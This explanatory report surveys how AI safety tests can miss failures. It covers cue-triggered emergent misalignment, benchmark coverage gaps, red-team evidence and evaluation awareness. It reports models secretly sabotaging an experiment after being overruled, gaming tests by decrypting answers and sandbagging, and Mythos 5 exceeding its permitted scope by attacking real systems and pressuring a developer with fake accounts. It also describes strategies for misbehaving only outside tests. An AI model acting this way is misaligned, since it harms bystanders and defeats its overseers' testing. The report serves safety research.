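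In all these experiments, the researchers knew what was missing from training because they had removed it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally found a less predictable failure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they named emergent misalignment. According to a summary in *Conditional misalignment*, a later paper by several of the same researchers (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

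The behaviour is more worrying for testing when it appears only with a trigger. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one giving Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it often identified as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

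Dubiński and colleagues showed that common remedies can unintentionally produce the same pattern. One remedy is to dilute the bad training data with harmless chat. GPT-4o models trained on such mixtures gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate exceeded 20% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string. In another test, a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

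In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) found that the pattern doesn't depend on mixing in good data. Saxena trained three open models only on harmful advice, and every training example included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. When the instruction was left out of the test prompts, the models trained on harmful medical advice behaved almost normally.

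| Model and training data | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% | Dubiński and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions | Dubiński and colleagues |
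| Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice | Start and end tags | 0.0% | 22.8% | Saxena |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bad medical advice | Start and end tags | 0.2% | 13.0% | Saxena |
| Gemma 3 12B, bad medical advice | Start and end tags | 1.0% | 12.2% | Saxena |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, risky financial advice | Start and end tags | 16.25% | 40.0% | Saxena |

Misalignment tied to a cue sometimes appears without it. The model trained on financial advice was misaligned often enough without the cue for ordinary tests to catch it.

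Most of these experiments use the same eight questions, with 50 or 100 sampled answers to each. Suppose a model gives 800 clean answers, 100 to each question. Even if the answers are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.37%. If one real prompt in ten contained the coding cue, and the model failed on those prompts as often as GPT-4o did on the test questions, the deployment failure rate would be about 2.2%, six times the bound. Sampling each question another 1,000 times wouldn't reveal these failures, because none of the questions contains the cue.

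A tester who knew the cue could add it to the test, but some cues are hard to guess. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It usually suppressed the persona, but repeating the instruction in a prompt brought it back. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought it back in a substantial share of answers.

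### How robust is the finding?

In a later replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley and colleagues had picked the eight standard questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on those eight.

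In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in one open model. They found that 40 examples of good financial advice removed most of the misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, this rapid recovery largely disappeared.

Schreiber and Goldstein have a simpler remedy, which is to stop the fine-tuning early. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding performance. But they used ordinary tests to decide when to stop, and the early-stopped versions of the two susceptible models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, both passed those tests. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a version trained on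 secure code.

Researchers deliberately trained these laboratory models on bad data. The closest evidence from a realistic training process is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, described by Dubiński and colleagues, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, and a developer who tested only chat would have missed it.

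Failures of this kind follow a pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated this on batches of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts are less predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar link for behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. Developers can therefore aim tests at prompts similar to the bad training data, but only if they know which data are bad.

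### How far benchmarks are from real use

Kaur tried to measure directly how much tests differ from deployment by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both in shared words and in meaning, using a small language model to represent the meaning.

| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
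|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to real queries. Part of this gap is expected, because harmful requests cover fewer subjects than everything people ask a chatbot. Items in a varied collection also have low similarity to one another, so the natural baseline would be how similar real queries are to one another.

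Kaur's more important caveat is that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, while AdvBench and HarmBench are meant to imitate attacks. Their prompts could be far from ordinary queries and still close to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The measurement does show that a clean result on these benchmarks is weak evidence about how a system behaves with ordinary users.

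Benchmarks also miss whole types of risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only known risks that the designers defined in advance, such as toxic language or a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 test for new forms of anticipated risks. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Designers stated what their benchmark leaves out in just 34% of cases.

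The review counts benchmarks without weighting them by how much developers rely on them. Testing for known risks is sensible, but it is a mistake to treat a good score as evidence about safety in general. The scores also omit detail, since 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm.

Two models with the same score can have quite different problems. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the original eight emergent-misalignment questions often differed substantially in which behaviours had become worse.

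### What more varied tests can do

There is good evidence that making tests more varied and realistic helps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. A similar change would work for testing. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed the moved coin about 41% of the time. If 2% of test levels had a moved coin and the agent never failed on the others, its overall failure rate would be about 0.8%, and 520 tests would have about a 99% chance of exposing the problem.

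However, varied training may not help if the variation is too small or of the wrong kind. CoinRun levels varied greatly in layout and difficulty, but the agent still learned to ignore the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within a small corner region of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Doing well on one unfamiliar test isn't conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may succeed on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

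Testers can also weight their results to match real use, as with the cats and dogs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of harmful request by how often real users make such requests. This still assumes that the model fails as often on real requests of each type as on the benchmark's versions, an assumption that did not hold when a road trip became a fishing trip.

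Replaying real conversations avoids much of this guesswork for past uses, and a developer can reduce the problem by restricting where a system may operate. Both approaches still require an assumption linking test results to future behaviour, because future use may differ from past use and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

The earlier formula can be extended to show what incomplete coverage costs. Suppose a share *u* of real use consists of inputs that the tests may have missed entirely, and every other input is at most *k* times as common in use as in the tests. In the worst case the system fails on all of the missed inputs, so

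deployment failure rate ≤ *k* × test failure rate + *u*

Three million tests without a failure put an upper bound of one in a million on the test failure rate. If *k* is 10 and *u* is 1%, the bound on the deployment failure rate is 1.001%. Running a thousand times as many tests would lower that bound only to 1.000001%. To claim a deployment failure rate below one in a million on this basis, a developer would have to show that fewer than one use in a million is of a kind the tests missed.

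## What does a red team's failure to find a flaw show?

A red team guesses where the system might be weak, tries something, and uses the response to choose the next attempt. A good team can find a flaw in an afternoon that random sampling would miss for years. When a team finds nothing, how much that shows depends on how well it searched and where it looked.

### Searching instead of sampling

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces to find serious misbehaviour by AI agents. In one, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20, and ten other models never did.

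One confirmed run proves that Gemini 3.1 Pro is capable of this. The 55% rate is harder to interpret because it applies to a single invented situation, which the researchers had adjusted repeatedly while running it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If one real task in a million resembled that situation, the model would fail roughly once in two million tasks, and if one in a thousand did, roughly once in 2,000. The search provides no evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

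The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with no failures in twenty runs could still have a failure rate as high as 14% in that situation. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model's low rate may be an artefact of the search, since a slightly different version of the scenario might have triggered the same behaviour in that model too. They advise against using the rates to rank models.

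Microsoft's red team has met the same difficulty in commercial products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a prompt draws one harmful answer, the team may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again or which other prompts would have the same effect. The team can estimate that likelihood, the prompt's elicitation probability, by repeating the prompt. In a test of an image generator for gender bias, it submitted each prompt 50 times and counted the results. These counts do not show how often users type similar prompts.

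### A lower bound that lags behind

The worst behaviour a red team finds is a lower bound on the worst the system can do. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how far this bound falls short. The model places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the true level rises by one unit per time step as AI improves. The estimate of that level is the highest level at which any test detects danger. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate never exceeds the true level.

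Suppose a regulator wants to know when systems pass a threshold *T*, and the true level is now *y*. If tests have the same detection rate *r* at every level, then

chance of having missed the crossing = exp(−*r* × (*y* − *T*))

Only tests between *T* and *y* matter, because easier tests can't show that a system has passed the threshold, and the system isn't yet capable enough to trigger harder ones. On average, the estimate is about 1/*r* units below the true level.

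Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing that is a quarter as sensitive. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce their results. The chances are calculated for a true level of 10, and the threshold is 5 in every row except the last.

| | Detection rate 2 | Detection rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before detection | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of missing the crossing | under 0.01% | 8% |
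| Chance of missing it if the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Chance of missing it if the threshold is also above that drop | over 80% | over 80% |

In the third row, the average delay for the weaker tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27. This isn't an improvement, because the average leaves out the 41% of crossings that nobody detects.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and real dangers can't be ranked on a single scale. Testers will also struggle to estimate the detection rate for abilities that no system has yet shown. But the hazard it illustrates is real. Where tests are sparse, the estimated level of danger stops rising while the true level keeps rising, and a regulator who sees only the estimate may conclude that systems have stopped becoming more dangerous.

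### When a failed search is evidence

A failed search should reassure a developer only if the same search would probably have succeeded against a flawed model. Kaur expresses this with two rates. Let *q₁* be the chance that one campaign, meaning a complete search from start to finish, finds harmful behaviour in a flawed model, and let *q₀* be the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Then

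evidence from a failed campaign = log₂[(1 − *q₀*) / (1 − *q₁*)] bits

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is flawed. The rates in the table are illustrative, not measurements of any real red team. The first four rows come from Kaur, and the last row shows the opposite kind of weakness.

| *q₁* (flawed model) | *q₀* (acceptable model) | Failed campaigns | Evidence | Probability of a flaw, starting from 50% |
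|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1 | 0.14 bits | 48% |

The campaign in the first row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Five campaigns of the 90%-against-85% kind together provide less. A search can reach an 85% success rate against acceptable models if it is so persistent, or its judge so lenient, that it nearly always turns up something. Its success is then weak evidence too, raising the odds of a flaw by only 6%. Kaur therefore objects to publishing an attack success rate alone, because a high rate against flawed models provides no evidence if the rate against acceptable models is just as high.

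When the search in the last row finds a flaw, the result is convincing because it multiplies the odds of a flaw by ten. But the search misses nine flawed models in ten, so finding nothing barely lowers those odds.

These figures apply to a whole campaign, not to each prompt. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one trial. The prompts come from the same person following the same line of thought, so they tend to fail together. Counting them as a hundred trials in the 90%-against-10% case would turn 3.17 bits into 317, which would make a flaw look practically impossible. Kaur requires a second trial to start fresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

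### Trying the search on a model known to be flawed

Testers can measure *q₁* by running the search on a positive control, a model they know has the flaw, and recording how often they find the flaw. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish the resulting rate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to classify the five models, and got them all right.

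The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost that evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The comparison was unusually hard for the agent because the two harmless versions behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. The agent's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

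Five models are too few to estimate Kaur's rates. At 95% confidence, the detection rate could be as low as 37% even after finding three saboteurs out of three, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% even after no false alarms on two harmless models. With a 37% detection rate, a clean audit would provide only 0.66 bits of evidence, even if the audit never raised false alarms. To establish that *q₁* is at least 90% and *q₀* at most 10%, each with 95% confidence, the auditors would need to classify 29 flawed and 29 acceptable models without a mistake.

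*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, had the same problem. It used ten planted models and one team of auditors, so its researchers concluded that they could not estimate detection rates. They also couldn't repeat the exercise with the same team, because the auditors would no longer be blind to the answers.

A control's flaw must also resemble the kind the red team is looking for. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs to do damage but not to hide it, so the result doesn't apply to a model that conceals its aims or recognises an audit.

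### Days instead of weeks

A detection rate measured with a three-week search doesn't apply to a three-day search. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they sometimes had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, and larger tests were becoming too expensive to run.

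Kaur's formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost when a search is shortened. Suppose a three-week search would find harmful behaviour in 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones, with the same chance of success each day. A three-day search would then find it in 28% of flawed models and 1.5% of acceptable ones. If the shorter search found nothing, it would provide 0.45 bits of evidence against a flaw, compared with 3.17 bits for the full three weeks. Someone who started at 50% should still put the probability of a flaw at 42%. The loss is smaller if a team finds most flaws in its first few days, and larger if it spends those days learning how the system works.

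More time wouldn't solve every problem. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said deadlines are short and access is limited because companies admit outside testers voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said. That pressure could discourage testers from publishing unwelcome findings, although Chan gave no example.

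The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a failure to find risks as a sign that risk is low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Readers of a published result can seldom tell how limited the search was. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises developers for running many exercises in private and releasing only short summaries with little detail about the method.

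### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often cite a lower attack success rate as evidence that one model is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these comparisons are invalid and that larger samples wouldn't fix them.

Some comparisons of red-teaming methods allow one method more attempts than another. One team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method generated 392 answers to each request and selected the most promising, while the rival generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

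Other studies count harmless requests as attacks. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, the reported success rate against two OpenAI models was above 80%. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

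The judge can also create a difference where none exists:

measured rate = (share of real failures flagged) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

In one example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge flags 90% of real failures and 30% of harmless answers, so the measured failure rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of real failures and 16% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 46%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

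Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to using red-teaming as an "existence proof", which doesn't require a success rate. To compare two models, a developer should attack both the same number of times and measure the judge's errors separately for each.

### Failures too rare to matter

A search that tries many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring answers will also collect the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers. Unless people review the flagged answers, the search will appear to succeed against almost any model, and *q₀* will be close to *q₁*.

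Real failures may also be too rare to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. A search with unlimited resources would therefore succeed against practically every model. The amount of effort the search took is a more useful result, since the practical aim of security is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

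A failure triggered only by a long string that nobody would type by accident adds almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use, though it may matter a great deal for deliberate misuse. The harm a failure could cause also needs separate study. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* points out that many exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears. They therefore don't show whether anyone could act on the content or how much it adds to what people can already find elsewhere.

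### Looking in the wrong place

Other researchers can check an exaggerated finding by repeating the prompt and measuring how often it works. When a red team misses a flaw because it lies outside the area they searched, there is no finding to check. Missing a flaw is therefore the more dangerous error when a developer offers a search that found nothing as evidence of safety.

A red team's instructions partly determine where it looks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an automated attacker 45 sets of instructions covering three kinds of harm and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both estimates are rough because the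 study covered so few kinds of harm and models, but they support the researchers' conclusion that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

Automating a search makes it faster but not necessarily wider. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks because the benchmarks fix the list of harms in advance. Neither people nor programs can find a harm that isn't on the list. In one open model, Gaikwad found harms in response to non-English prompts that English benchmarks had missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training only in English had transferred surprisingly well. They left open whether the same holds for languages with less training data. A search that finds no flaws in English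 is therefore some evidence about other languages, but how much depends on the model and the language.

The flaw may also lie outside the model. In one Microsoft product that processed video, the red team found a serious security hole in an outdated software component, which a search of the AI model alone would have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm that could occur in a particular product and working backwards to the ways it might happen. This is difficult when several AI agents interact, a setting that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out as particularly hard for red teams.

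Searching the same area more thoroughly can lower the probability of a flaw only so far. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a flaw, and that any flaw is equally likely to lie inside or outside the area a red team searches. If the team finds nothing, and its search would have found any flaw in that area, the probability that the model has a flaw falls only from 50% to 33%. A second team can't reduce it further by searching the same area, but would reduce it to 20% by thoroughly searching half of the remaining area and finding nothing.

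## What happens when the system recognises a test?

Even a thorough search for flaws reveals little about how a model behaves in real use if it behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether the model states this or researchers infer it. In an AISI test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes tests by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research in which Chinese models went from near-zero evaluation awareness to close to American levels within a few months.

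### Why more tests don't solve the problem

Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share *a* of test runs. All its failures then come from the remaining runs, so

failure rate in tests = (1 − *a*) × failure rate when the model suspects nothing

If the model seldom suspects a test in real use, the developer needs to know how often it fails when it suspects nothing. With 95% confidence, 520 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.57% on the overall failure rate in tests. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, the bound on its failure rate in the other 4% is 0.57% divided by 0.04, or about 14%. Three million clean runs would lower the overall bound to one in a million, but the bound for runs where the model suspects nothing would be one in 40,000. If the model suspects every test, no number of clean runs can bound that rate.

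The 14% is only an illustration. A model can consider that a scenario might be a test without concluding that it is, and Mythos 5.2 may behave the same way in either case. But the formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that runs where the model suspects nothing resemble real use. If a model recognises tests by their dramatic temptations, the remaining runs will mostly be dull ones where it would have behaved well anyway.

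A deceptive model could pass every test without recognising any of them. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* describes a strategy from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which the model misbehaves only when the current input could not appear in an evaluation. The model then has to be sure about only a few real situations, such as those that give it powers no tester would grant. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that a model that misbehaved whenever it saw no sign of a test would have to notice every test to avoid being caught.

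### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognition alone does not spoil a test. According to *A framework for eval awareness*, a good evaluation should elicit the same behaviour the model would show in deployment, and a model can notice a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic asks Claude to behave as usual when it notices a test. Its constitution for Claude, quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real".

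Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure whether awareness affected what the model did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The percentage would be the same whether the model became more careful or more reckless in those transcripts.

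Whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognises a test can depend on what it thinks the test measures. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the example of a model in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The model correctly identifies the evaluation but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse. The paper also tracks OpenAI's o3 model through the part of its training meant to make it more capable. The share of samples from alignment tests in which o3 mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. In many of the tests, misaligned actions stayed as common as before or became more common.

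*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* measured how compliance in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, varied with the model's guess about what the user was testing. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Part of this gap may reflect the requests themselves, since a more alarming request is more likely to look like a safety test. If the guesses do affect compliance, researchers who suppress all test awareness at once remove some guesses that make the model more compliant and some that make it less so, and the measured failure rate could rise or fall.

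Counting what models say about tests also misses any awareness they leave unstated. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that a model may still act on awareness it doesn't state. In an OpenAI test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 took misaligned actions in 95.2% of samples late in its capability training, but in 0.7% by the time of its release. The share of samples in which it wrote about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

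### Telling a model that it is in a test

A more direct approach is to keep the task the same and change only the information the model has about the test. The results of such experiments conflict.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

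Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment and found that telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

The study's comparison with production is weaker evidence than its experiment, because it depends on how well the two sets of decisions match. If the evaluations contained harder decisions, models would do worse in them even if they were unaware of being tested. The experiment avoids this problem, but it told the models what the objective was. It therefore shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but not how much of the original gap those beliefs explain.

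Other researchers found that mentioning testing made models behave better. *WARP* examined how well browser agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, using six models, four benchmarks and 4,608 runs. On one benchmark, adding an explicit cue that the task was an evaluation cut the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A neutral cue of the same length did not have this effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated.

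The most dramatic result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study posted on the forum LessWrong. It used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, and added one line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

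A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line in the prompt would have underestimated its cheating in the same task by a factor of almost five. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, covered one honeypot and used the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments, so the effect on a typical task may be smaller. On peralice's wider benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs without being told anything, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which is consistent with it recognising honeypots, although one task is weak evidence.

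These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The line in the LessWrong study mentions the agent's behaviour, so it hints at the objective as well as revealing the test. Hsu and Arnesen also found that naming the objective matters. The *WARP* result is harder to explain this way, but the models and tasks differed, and finding no significant change does not rule out an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

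Recognition can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers. That makes a model look more capable than it is. A model can also look less capable than it is. In a test where o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, the released version deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples.

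### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as a simulation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

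*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which models at first had good reason to believe that nothing was real. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted later evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers were running exercises in which a model has to obtain protected information from a simulated network, and they had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, XenoSpectrum reports. In the worst run, after failing to solve the exercise by permitted means, it submitted malicious code to a software project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the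 developer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". The developer never accepted the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

### Replaying the attack

The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the developer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers made such a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Mythos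 5 then resumed the task in a simulation without internet access, where another program made up the results of its actions.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. With 95% confidence, the true rate under these conditions is at least 89%. The researchers also asked the model directly about the developer instead of letting it continue. Once about four additions were in place, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

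If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 other additions, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. The drop is large, but 12% is still an alarming rate of attacks on a real person after an explicit instruction not to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, and all 15 supported the view that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as evidence of this, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were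 fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The replay was still a simulation, and the model may have recognised this despite the added information. The mismatch between the models' answers and actions also depends on what they were asked. Six of seven models often attacked after saying that an attack would harm a real person, but only three clearly did so after saying that the developer was real.

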